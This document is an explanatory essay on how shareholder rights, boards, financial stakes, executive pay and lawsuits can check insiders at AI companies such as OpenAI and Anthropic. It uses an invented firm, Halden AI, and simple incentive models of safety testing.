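# Using Shareholder Rights, Outside Directors, Financial Stakes and Lawsuits to Check Insiders at AI Companies

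## Insiders, outsiders and the basics of company control

Corporate governance is the mix of law, contract and custom that determines who directs a company, whose interests those people must serve, and who can stop them. In most industries, it is about protecting investors' money from managers who might waste or steal it. At companies that build advanced AI, governance also matters because these companies largely decide for themselves when to train a more powerful system, how long to test it and whether to release it. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a set of slides for a conference in Hamburg, argues that corporate law already is AI law.

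The difficulty is that the people best placed to judge the danger also have the most to gain from discounting it. These are the insiders: the founders, executives, directors and controlling owners who can direct what a company does. They see the test results first, and they hold large stakes. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began trading on the stock market on November 19, 2026 as a $1.5 trillion company, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts the holding of each of its seven co-founders at about 240 million shares, which at that value comes to roughly $20 billion apiece. (Each has pledged to give 80% of it away.)

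An outside party is anyone the company affects who does not run it, including minority investors, trusts, state governments and the public. They can bear much of the harm from a bad decision and usually hear about it late.

### Four kinds of insider conduct

Insiders can fail outsiders in several ways, and a tool that works well against one kind of failure may be useless against another. The examples involve an invented company, Halden AI.

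*Self-dealing* means taking value that belongs to the company's other owners. For example, Halden's chief executive secretly owns a data center and has Halden rent it at twice the market price. The excess rent is paid at the other shareholders' expense.

*Concealment* means withholding facts that others need to judge what the company is doing. For example, Halden's safety team finds that a new model can help novices make a pathogen. A funding round closes that week, so an executive cuts the finding from the report to the board.

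*Breaking a safety commitment* means going back on a stated promise to test, limit, delay or disclose AI work in order to reduce harm. For example, Halden has publicly promised outside testers eight weeks with every new model. It breaks that commitment if it releases a model after two weeks because a rival has announced a launch.

*Taking risks whose harm falls on the public* does not require lying or breaking a promise. Suppose Halden's directors read an accurate memo about a lawful release that will earn $2 billion but has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage to hospitals, banks and power companies. Halden is worth $100 billion, so even if it lost every lawsuit, it could pay for only a tenth of the damage. The directors approve the release because, on average, it leaves Halden's owners $1 billion ahead, even though it leaves everybody else $9 billion behind.

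These cases differ in who loses. The overpriced lease hurts shareholders, who have votes, lawyers and a body of law built largely to protect them. The public gamble makes shareholders richer on average. Concealment and broken promises can hurt or benefit shareholders, depending on whether the hidden fact or the dropped test would have cost them money.

### Shares, boards and documents

A share is a unit of ownership that normally carries a claim on the company's money and a vote. If the company fails, shareholders lose only what they paid for their shares, so Halden's owners can disregard any damage beyond what the company is worth.

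A company can separate control rights, which are powers to elect, remove, approve or veto, from profit-linked stakes, which are claims whose value rises and falls with the company's profits. Anthropic has separated them almost completely. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document for its share sale, describes one class of stock consisting of a single share with 50.1% of the general vote and no right to any money. Another class has full economic rights and no vote, except where the law requires one. Unequal share classes have become more common. Lichtenberg, drawing on data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, reports that 41% of US initial public offerings (IPOs, a company's first sale of shares to the public) in 2025 involved more than one class, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

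Shareholders elect the directors, who make up the board. The board hires and fires the officers, meaning the chief executive and other senior managers, and approves the largest decisions. The officers run the company day to day. One person can hold all three roles. Dario Amodei, for example, owns Anthropic shares, sits on its board and is its chief executive.

State law sets the background rules, and most of the other rules are in three kinds of document. The charter, which the company files with the state, creates the classes of shares and can state a purpose. Changing it normally takes a board decision and a shareholder vote. The bylaws cover procedure, such as how to call a meeting, and the board can often amend them alone. Investor contracts bind the company to particular investors and are usually confidential. A safety promise in the charter is therefore harder to drop than one in the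 bylaws, and a promise on the company's website is not part of any of these documents.

In young companies, contracts with investors do much to determine who has control. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) explains that venture capital firms, which buy stakes in start-ups, insist on board seats and preferred shares. Holders of preferred shares are typically paid before ordinary shareholders and can often veto major decisions. Investors can end up in control this way. At NetScaler, a start-up the paper cites, the venture firm Sequoia came to own 60% and the founder was left with 3%. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, took billions from investors while shielding their boards from investor pressure.

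### What directors owe, and how courts judge them

Directors owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty. Care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, and loyalty requires them to put the company ahead of their own financial interests. In Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are both incorporated, loyalty also requires a real effort to monitor the risks most critical to the business.

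Under the business judgment rule, courts will not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest, even if it turned out terribly. Defenders of the rule usually argue that judges have no special talent for business, and that directors would avoid taking risks if they expected a lawsuit after every failure.

Halden's lease gets no such deference if the chief executive approved it, because the chief executive is on both sides of the deal. The executive who cut the pathogen finding also has a problem, because the rule depends on the board making an informed choice and the cut prevented that. The trillion-dollar gamble probably survives, which is uncomfortable but is how the rule is meant to work, since the directors read an accurate memo and chose what made money for the company. Their Halden shares do not count as a conflict here because they give the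 directors the same interest as the other shareholders.

### Public benefit corporations and listed companies

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic is a PBC, and the purpose in its charter is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly so that humanity gains in the long run. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit arm with capped investor returns in 2019. That arm became a Delaware PBC in October 2025, still under the nonprofit's control.

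The form is less strict than it sounds. Directors must balance competing interests, but the statute doesn't specify how much weight safety should get, and the business judgment rule protects the balance they strike. The people affected have no right to sue over it, and although shareholders do, courts give directors wide latitude. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that some scholars consider the form nearly redundant, because directors of an ordinary corporation can mostly consider the public already if they want to.

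Directors of a PBC who want to turn down profit for the sake of safety can cite a statute to defend their decision, but the statute does much less to move directors who are unwilling. *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) reports this complaint from Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who opposed the company's restructuring plans. Hedley argued that OpenAI had an enforceable obligation to put the public's interest above profit and would lose it under the default version of a PBC. That seems right on the wording of the statute, since a duty to balance safety against profit is weaker than a duty to put safety first. How firmly OpenAI is bound to prioritize safety therefore depends largely on the extra commitments it made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it converted.

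Whether a company is private or listed is separate from its legal form. A private company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Its investors get mainly the information that their contracts and a few statutory rights entitle them to, and the public gets mostly what the company chooses to publish. A listed company must file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, and its top executives must personally certify the annual report. Investors can sell their shares if they dislike what they read in these reports.

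Going public gives outside shareholders more information than power. Anthropic told buyers of its public shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that goes to a stockholder vote. The information can also be limited. According to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, Meta disclosed its AI risks in 2025 in a single sentence, saying roughly that its AI projects might not succeed and that this could hurt the business.

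### A test for outside checks

An outside check on insiders works only if someone has a reason to act, enough information to know when action is needed, a legal power they can use in time, and protection against insiders taking that power away.

An investor in Halden has a strong financial reason to fight the overpriced lease but lacks the information to do so, with no way to find out who owns the data center. The same investor stands to gain from the trillion-dollar gamble, so more votes or better reports for that investor would not help the public there.

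Timing matters more for AI than for most products, because a court cannot undo the harm a released model has already done. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's death, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI overrode its safety team's request for more testing time so that it could release GPT-4o before a competitor's launch. They filed in August 2025, about fifteen months after the release. A lawsuit filed that late may bring compensation, and fear of another may make a company more careful. But only someone who knew about the safety team's request and had the power to veto the launch could have delayed it.

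The power to check insiders may not last. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was a PBC under Nevada law for about a year before it became an ordinary corporation. OpenAI's nonprofit board had clear authority to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. Within days, nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, Altman was back, and most of the directors responsible were gone. At Anthropic, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust hold no shares in the company and elect a majority of its directors, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust.

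### Who owns and who controls the main AI developers

At the leading AI companies, the size of an owner's stake is a poor guide to how much control it has. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company, even though it owned about 26% of that company after the 2025 restructuring, slightly less than Microsoft. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the Foundation's interest at the end of 2025 at $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to shares. The Foundation's percentage has probably fallen since. OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, which alone would reduce a 26% stake to about 23% if the Foundation bought none of the new shares.

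OpenAI is still private. In June 2026 it submitted confidential paperwork for a listing (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026), but Altman ruled out going public that year in an interview (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026).

Anthropic's offering raised $81.3 billion, breaking the $75 billion record that SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns xAI, set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). On Lichtenberg's figures, the seven co-founders together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic, but their single special share outvotes all the public shares combined on nearly everything except the directors the trust picks. Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock. Amazon's stake cannot exceed 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*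 (Rijo, 2026).

| Developer | Form and listing, December 2026 | Main owners | Who controls it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | PBC, private | Microsoft about 27%, OpenAI Foundation about 26%, employees and other investors about 47% (before the February 2026 round) | OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors |
| Anthropic | PBC, listed on Nasdaq since November 2026 | Co-founders, employees, public investors, Amazon, Google | Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most directors; co-founders cast 50.1% of the general vote |
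| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed since June 2026 | SpaceX shareholders | Elon Musk |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, listed | Alphabet shareholders | Alphabet's board; founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold shares with ten votes each |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation, listed | Meta shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with ten votes each |

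## What a financial stake makes an outsider want

The usual argument for giving outsiders a share of a company's profits is that people guard their own money. It comes from agency theory, the branch of economics that studies what happens when one person makes decisions and another bears the consequences. Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the theory its standard form in *Theory of the Firm* (1976), where they imagined an entrepreneur selling part of a business she had owned outright. After the sale, she no longer bears the full cost of a needless private jet, because the buyers pay part of it.

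An insider who owns a fraction a of the company and diverts an amount D receives D but loses aD on her own shares, for a net gain of (1 − a)D. An outsider who owns a fraction s loses sD. Suppose the chief executive of Halden AI owns 10% of it and overcharges it by $50 million a year on the data center lease. The executive gains a net $45 million a year. An investor with 5% of Halden loses $2.5 million a year and could sensibly pay accountants and lawyers up to that amount each year to stop it. Someone with 0.001% loses $500 a year and will probably do nothing.

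Jensen and Meckling added that buyers expect this and pay less for the shares. The entrepreneur therefore bears the expected cost of her own future diversions and has a reason to offer audits or vetoes in return for a better price. But this works only because the potential victims are the people buying the shares. The hospitals and banks that a reckless release would hurt aren't buying anything from Halden's founders, so nobody lowers the price to account for their losses.

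### Why a bigger stake does not help with safety

Suppose a safety measure, such as two more months of testing, costs the company C and cuts the chance of a serious accident by Δp. The accident would cost the company L, through lost customers, lawsuits and so on, and would cause everyone else harm valued at H.

A shareholder with a fraction s of the company pays sC for the measure and can expect to save s × Δp × L. The s cancels, so every shareholder, whatever the size of their stake, gains from the measure only if Δp × L exceeds C. Society gains if Δp × (L + H) exceeds C.

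Suppose testing costs $1 billion (C) and lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point (Δp), and that a disaster would cost shareholders $50 billion (L) and everyone else $450 billion (H). The testing saves shareholders an expected $0.5 billion, half of what it costs them, so they refuse it, even though it saves society as a whole an expected $5 billion.

| Who | Cost of the measure | Expected saving | Net result |
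| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All shareholders together | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| Owner of 1%, with no other exposure | $10 million | $5 million | −$5 million |
| Owner of 1% who also bears 0.2% of the outside harm | $10 million | $14 million | +$4 million |
| Society, including shareholders | $1 billion | $5 billion | +$4 billion |

Giving a charity or a state 5% of Halden's profits therefore gives it no new reason to insist on the testing and a small reason to oppose the testing, since 5% of the shareholders' net loss is $25 million.

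Shareholders side with the public when the company has enough to lose. If the same accident would wipe out $150 billion of the company's value, the testing saves them $1.5 billion and they should be willing to pay for it. For Anthropic, a $150 billion loss would be about a tenth of its market value at listing. But C also grows with the company, because two months of lost sales cost a large business more than a small one.

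C also depends on what rivals do, since much of the cost of a delay is customers lost to them. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing as committing the company to host embedded evaluators (outside assessors with continuing access) whether or not other companies do, but to slow frontier development only if the whole industry does.

Δp, the amount by which the delay reduces the risk, is the least certain number in this calculation. An executive who honestly thinks two more months of testing would cut the risk by 0.1 points rather than 1 will conclude that even society loses from the delay. An executive who just wants the revenue will say the same thing, and outsiders will struggle to tell the two apart.

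### Owners who hold a bit of everything

Some shareholders do bear part of H. A pension fund that owns shares in an AI company also owns shares in the banks, insurers and power companies that an accident would damage. If the fund bears a fraction h of the outside harm, it gains from the measure when Δp × (sL + hH) exceeds sC. This requires h to be more than a ninth of s, so a fund that owns 1% of the company has to bear more than about 0.11% of the outside harm.

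That condition is fairly easy to meet. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns roughly 1.5% of the world's listed shares. If it held 1.5% of Halden as well, it would gain from the testing as long as more than a ninth of the outside harm fell on listed companies. It would also care less about Halden losing customers to a listed rival, because it would own part of that rival too.

The theory has two weaknesses even in principle. Deaths and lost freedoms mostly don't show up in share prices, so a portfolio's value reflects only part of H. An owner of everything also owns the companies waiting to use the new model, so delay costs it more.

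Climate change is the closest real test, and the evidence is mixed. *The Big Three and corporate carbon emissions around the world* (Azar et al., 2021) found that companies in which BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street held larger stakes went on to emit less carbon. The three asset managers also focused their private meetings on big emitters. That is what the theory predicts, though it's only a correlation.

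Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst explain in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019) why index fund managers might not try very hard to supervise companies. At an annual fee of 0.1%, work that makes clients $100 million richer earns the manager only $100,000 a year. Managers also want business from the companies they are supposed to supervise. Roberto Tallarita doubts in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023) that diversified owners can do much about climate change. Events since 2024 support these doubts. Under political pressure in the United States, State Street and JPMorgan's fund arm left Climate Action 100+, the main investor coalition pressing large emitters, and BlackRock cut back its role.

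In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a Delaware court refused to hold directors liable for harm to their shareholders' other investments, so the law doesn't require directors to protect those investments. Diversified owners will probably apply mild pressure for safety, but it seems unwise to rely on them to stop a profitable launch.

### Caps, warrants and windfalls

AI companies have tried to change the terms of financial stakes as well as who holds them. The best-known attempt is OpenAI's 2019 profit cap. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, investors agreed to limit their returns to at most 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

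A cap on returns makes investors cautious only when they are near it. Suppose someone invested $10 million under a hundredfold cap, so they could receive at most $1 billion. Once their share is worth $1 billion, they gain nothing if a gamble doubles the company's value, but they lose money if it fails. When their share is worth only $50 million, the cap has almost no effect on whether they favor the gamble. A hundredfold cap is also very high, since a $10 billion investment would reach it only after paying out $1 trillion.

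The nonprofit's claim worked the opposite way, because the part above the cap paid out only if OpenAI became extremely successful. An ordinary investor holding that claim would have wanted OpenAI to take more risks. The nonprofit's legal duty to its mission was supposed to restrain it.

*The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) traces the cap's removal to a May 2025 letter to employees in which Sam Altman promised "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock." The restructuring followed that October. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, swapped its claim for about 26% of the shares and a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares later. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) valued the 26% stake at roughly $130 billion.

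Critics thought the price was far too low. Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that the nonprofit had previously held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. He put its fair share at more than half, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI's answer was the warrant, which gives the Foundation significant additional equity if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

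From a safety standpoint, the warrant is an odd thing to give a watchdog because it can make recklessness more profitable. Suppose OpenAI starts at $500 billion and can choose between a careful path that ends at $4.5 trillion for certain and a reckless one with an 80% chance of $5.5 trillion and a 20% chance of nothing. With a 26% stake and no warrant, and ignoring new share sales, the Foundation expects $1.17 trillion from the careful path and $1.14 trillion from the reckless one, so it has a financial reason to prefer the careful path. If the warrant gave it another 5% of the company (an invented figure) once the company's value had grown more than tenfold, the reckless path would be worth $1.36 trillion to the Foundation, more than the careful one.

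In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a more general way to share extreme success. AI companies would sign a binding promise to give away part of any profits that are extraordinarily large relative to world economic output, 1% of which is now more than $1 trillion a year. The promise costs little to make early, because no company knows in advance whether it will earn that much. O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that Delaware law lets directors make it.

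The clause is mainly a plan for sharing wealth, and it has many merits as one. Its effect on safety is probably small. It reduces what a company would keep after winning a race to build the most powerful systems, which should make racing slightly less attractive. But it doesn't make anyone pay for an accident along the way, and its beneficiaries receive nothing unless some company becomes enormous.

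Governments could hold stakes too. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026) describes OpenAI exploring a 5% share for the US government. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a US sovereign wealth fund the month before, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). A government already bears much of H through its citizens and its budget, so it has a reason to care even without shares. Shares would bring it revenue from the companies it regulates, which would help pay for public services but is a slightly worrying incentive for a regulator.

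### Anthropic's fund and its founders' pledge

Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which may make large gifts to charities or pay groups of people directly, such as workers displaced by AI. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Canelakes (2026) reports in *Voluntary, revocable* that the baseline is the $83 offering price, so the board could first add shares at about $124.50. At that price, the fund's original shares would be worth about $105 billion, and the extra 2% would add more than $40 billion.

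The fund does not act as a check on insiders, and Anthropic doesn't present it as one. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, and Lichtenberg reports that the fund's 846.8 million shares are non-voting. The fund also gives more when Anthropic grows.

The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares is more interesting, because the founders do have votes. The pledge was worth $112 billion at the offering price, but the share filing calls such pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Canelakes notes that the timing, amounts and recipients are undecided.

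If the founders keep it, each one's stake would fall from about 1.4% of the company to about 0.28%. In the safety model, this changes nothing for a founder who cares only about money, because the stake scales the costs and benefits of testing equally. A founder who also cares about the public and holds 1.4% has to count each dollar of public harm as at least 0.16 cents of personal loss before the testing looks worthwhile. At 0.28%, the threshold falls to about 0.03 cents, so less concern for the public is enough to favor testing.

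This reasoning assumes that founders stop caring about money once they have promised to give it away, which is doubtful. Someone who plans to spend $16 billion on curing diseases has a strong reason to want $32 billion to spend on it.

The pledge also widens the gap between the founders' financial stake and their control. Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that a founder retains a say over the controlling share by keeping just 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the listing. Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel (2019) warn about this arrangement in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, because a controller with few shares (in Jensen and Meckling's terms, an *a* close to zero) bears little of the cost of taking value from the company. Giving the shares away weakens the founders' profit motive but also leaves them with less to lose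 from self-dealing.

Sam Altman is in a similar position for a different reason. He has no equity in OpenAI. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) quotes him telling an interviewer in October 2026 that if putting the mission first makes the share price fall, "then it falls". A chief executive without shares has no direct financial gain from rushing a launch, but he also loses nothing directly if the company overpays a business he owns, so outsiders have more reason to watch his other investments.

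### Suppliers and staff

The companies that supply AI developers with chips and computing often pay or lend them money too. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and as part of its 2025 restructuring OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (Fortune, 2025). For an owner that is also a supplier, the stake no longer cancels out. If two months of testing cut OpenAI's spending on Microsoft's servers by $2 billion, and Microsoft earned 30% on that spending, Microsoft would lose $600 million on top of its share of OpenAI's own costs.

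Anthropic's contracts tie money to growth more directly. Rijo found that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, which are redacted in the published contracts. A launch that slips by a month normally costs the company a month of sales, but if the delay makes it miss a target, it may also have to replace billions of dollars of funding on worse terms. Outsiders can't judge how often that will happen without knowing what the targets are.

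Lenders have different interests. Broadcom, a chip maker, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, which pay 9% interest in normal conditions, in place of cash rent for equipment. A lender gets the same interest whether Anthropic does well or extremely well, and can lose everything if Anthropic fails. It should therefore favor any precaution that makes failure less likely, even one that annoys shareholders. Broadcom's interests are mixed, however, because it also wants Anthropic to rent more chips.

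Employees may matter most. OpenAI staff sold shares in early 2024 at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls such employees, along with suppliers who own shares, "superstakeholders" because they want growth as much as any investor does and, unlike an investor, can cripple the company by leaving. OpenAI staff showed this power in 2023, when their revolt brought Altman back. Workers on a plain salary tend to prefer a stable employer, but AI researchers with shares have little to fear from a failed gamble because another laboratory will hire them.

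Anthropic's employees have a milder version of the same incentive. About half take part in a program in which the company adds up to three shares for every one they pledge to charity. Many can't sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Until then, both their wealth and their planned giving depend on one company's share price.

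### Paying executives to be careful

Companies can also design pay to encourage caution, but paying in shares does the reverse, at least for risks to the public. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* notes that companies often pay directors in stock, which helps align them with stockholders' financial interests. In *Bank CEO incentives and the credit crisis*, Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz (2011) found that banks whose chief executives had incentives closer to their shareholders' did no better in the 2008 crisis, and perhaps did worse.

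One alternative is deferred pay that behaves like a debt, such as a large company pension that the executive loses if the company goes bankrupt. Rangarajan Sundaram and David Yermack (2007), in *Pay Me Later*, studied 237 large US companies and found that chief executives with more of this pay ran their companies more conservatively. Cory Cassell and colleagues (2012), in *Seeking Safety*, found that such companies had less volatile share prices, borrowed less and spent less on research and development. Cautious people may choose this kind of pay, so it is unclear from these studies how much of the caution the pay causes. Such a pension also gives an executive a reason to prevent accidents that would bankrupt the company, but not accidents that ruin other people and leave the company solvent.

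Clawbacks let a company take back pay it has already handed out. US-listed companies, now including Anthropic, must recover executive bonuses that were based on accounts they later had to correct. That rule doesn't cover broken safety promises, though a board could write a wider one. Lilian Chan and colleagues found that companies that adopted clawbacks voluntarily produced more reliable accounts (*The effects of firm-initiated clawback provisions*, 2012), but their managers switched to raising reported profits in ways the clawbacks didn't cover, such as cutting research spending (*Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, 2015).

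The most direct method is to tie pay to safety itself. Caroline Flammer and colleagues (2019) found that large US companies that tied executive pay to social and environmental goals went on to cut emissions and produce more green patents. But in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) examined the pay plans of the hundred largest US companies and found that the targets were mostly narrow and that outsiders usually couldn't tell whether executives had met them.

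Bonuses tied to safety measures can reward executives even in a year with a fatal disaster. In April 2010 Transocean's Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, killing eleven people and causing the largest marine oil spill in history. The company then told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety, and paid executives bonuses partly on that basis. The claim was true by the company's own measures, which tracked the rate and potential severity of incidents across its whole fleet. The executives gave the safety bonuses away after a public outcry.

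An AI company could easily repeat the mistake by paying for fewer rude chatbot replies when the real danger is a rare catastrophe. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests giving staff a variable number of shares after three years, depending on how well the company has met its safety goals. It concedes that some dangers will take much longer than that to appear, and that recruits won't accept pay that arrives in ten years. It also recommends that someone outside management judge how well the goals were met, which seems essential.

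The chapter also suggests borrowing money on unusual terms and paying people in cash instead of shares. One such loan needs no repayment if the company meets its social goals. Another converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission, diluting the stake of anyone who had pushed them to do so. Both require lenders willing to accept a lower return, and there are probably too few of them to fund a frontier AI company.

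### Amoral drift, and owners who care

So far the owners in this account have cared only about money. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales (2017) assume, more realistically, that many shareholders also care about what their company does to other people. They show how such a company can still turn "dirty", a process they call amoral drift.

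If a clean company's shares trade at $100, a bidder might offer $110, planning to drop the clean policy and do $30 of damage to the public per share. A shareholder who minds public damage half as much as her own losses would reject the deal if the choice were hers alone, because she would count the damage as a $15 loss against a $10 gain. But she is one of a million shareholders, and her decision will almost certainly not affect whether the bid succeeds. So she accepts the offer, and so does everyone else. Directors who expect this may adopt the dirty policy themselves to keep the bidder away. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law requires them to maximize the share price.

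The remedy is to have shareholders vote on the policy directly, since voters aren't offered a $10 check to weigh against their conscience. In the model Eleonora Broccardo, Hart and Zingales present in *Exit versus Voice* (2022), voting produces the best outcome for society if most investors are even slightly socially responsible, while selling shares in protest works much less well.

In the safety model, a little concern for the public might be enough to make a shareholder vote for the testing measure. Someone with 1,000 of Anthropic's roughly 17 billion shares would lose about $30 if it passed, so she only has to be willing to pay $30 to spare the public $4.5 billion of expected harm.

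In *Get Real!*, Rob Bauer, Tobias Ruof and Paul Smeets (2021) describe a Dutch pension fund that gave its members a binding vote on whether to push companies harder on sustainability. About two-thirds voted yes, including many who expected it to lower their returns. These members may be more altruistic than the average technology investor, but the result counts against the assumption that owners want only money.

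Shareholders at the leading AI companies have almost no way to act on these preferences. However generous Anthropic's public shareholders are, the founders' single share outvotes them in every general vote. The same arrangement protects the company from hostile bidders, so Hart and Zingales's version of drift is unlikely there. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that in AI the pressure comes from staff and suppliers instead. A weak share price could add to that pressure. Axios suggested that some investors might discount Anthropic's stock because the company is a public benefit corporation, and a lower price makes it more expensive to raise money and keep employees.

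In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, Lévesque (2026) compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that, despite their different structures, they resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest." That fits the theory of drift, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that all three need vast amounts of capital and the people who supply it expect a return.

### Can a charity that lives on growth vote to slow it?

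This question matters at OpenAI because the Foundation appoints the directors and also gets its wealth from its shares in the company. In the model, the testing measure would cost a 26% owner $130 million and save the public $4.5 billion. A charity devoted to humanity should readily accept that trade.

The Foundation might still vote against safety, even if it sincerely wanted to do good and did the math correctly. If it believed that each dollar of its grants did more than about $35 of good, it would conclude that the $130 million mattered more than the accident. That belief is plausible, since charities that fund cheap life-saving medicine often claim higher returns.

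The Foundation doesn't need the money for now. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). A 10% fall in the value of its equity would cost it $14 billion, or about 340 years of giving at that rate. But it has also promised $25 billion for health and for protection against AI's risks, without setting a date, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). The more people come to depend on those grants, the harder it will be to vote for anything that shrinks them. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen already calls the nonprofit's control "illusory", because he sees no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business.

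The Foundation could remove the conflict by selling its shares. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) points out that the Foundation's power over the board comes from a separate class of stock, so it could sell its entire 26% and still choose the directors. Bracy raises this as a risk for investors, who might have a controller with no interest in the share price, but it looks more like an advantage for the public. The Foundation would give up future gains and struggle to find buyers for $140 billion of shares in a private company, but it could sell gradually after a listing and put the money into almost anything other than AI.

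Anthropic has avoided the problem by separating the financial stake from the vote. Its Public Benefit Fund has the money but no vote, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors and, according to Anthropic, has trustees with no financial interest in the outcome. The trustees have no grants to protect when they consider a delay, but they also lack the financial motive that leads a 5% investor to hire accountants and find out who owns the data center.

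## What shareholders can elect, block and change by vote

An investor who learns that Halden's chief executive secretly owns the data center would usually act on it by voting. Shareholders elect directors and vote on charter changes, mergers and proposals from other shareholders. They don't vote on budgets, contracts or the release of a new model, so their votes affect safety mostly by changing who the directors are or the rules directors work under.

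### How votes come apart from money

Supervoting shares carry more than one vote each. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, a founder who owns a fraction f of the company casts 10f / (1 + 9f) of the votes. That is more than half when f exceeds one eleventh, so the founder can sell 90% of the company and still outvote all other shareholders combined.

Non-voting shares let a company raise money without giving investors votes. Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock in Anthropic, called Class N. When either company sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become Class A, the voting stock sold to the public, so the buyer gets votes that the seller didn't have.

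A proxy is authority to vote someone else's shares. Most proxies cover a single meeting, but an irrevocable one can last for years. Rijo found two irrevocable proxies among the contracts Anthropic filed. They let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities, which have a financial stake in Anthropic but no independent say in it.

Anthropic's Class F share gives its founders more secure control than supervoting stock would. A founder with ten-vote shares loses control if the company issues enough new stock to other people, but Class F always carries 50.1% of the general vote. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* compares the plan to the one at Palantir, a data analysis company, where a special class of stock raises the three founders' share of the vote to just under half.

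### What investors negotiate in a private company

Venture investors bargain for board seats and vetoes because founders and employees usually outvote them early on. A director whom only the preferred shareholders can elect receives board papers as well as a vote. The vetoes, known as protective provisions, are charter terms that require the investors' consent for certain acts, typically selling the company, issuing shares that rank ahead of theirs, borrowing above a limit and changing the size of the board.

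These rights are narrower than they look, because Delaware courts read them literally. In a 1989 case over Warner Communications, preferred shareholders with a veto over harmful charter changes could not use it to block a merger that had the same effect. Nine years later, preferred shareholders of Avatex won a similar case because their veto covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise." A safety veto should include those words so that it also covers mergers.

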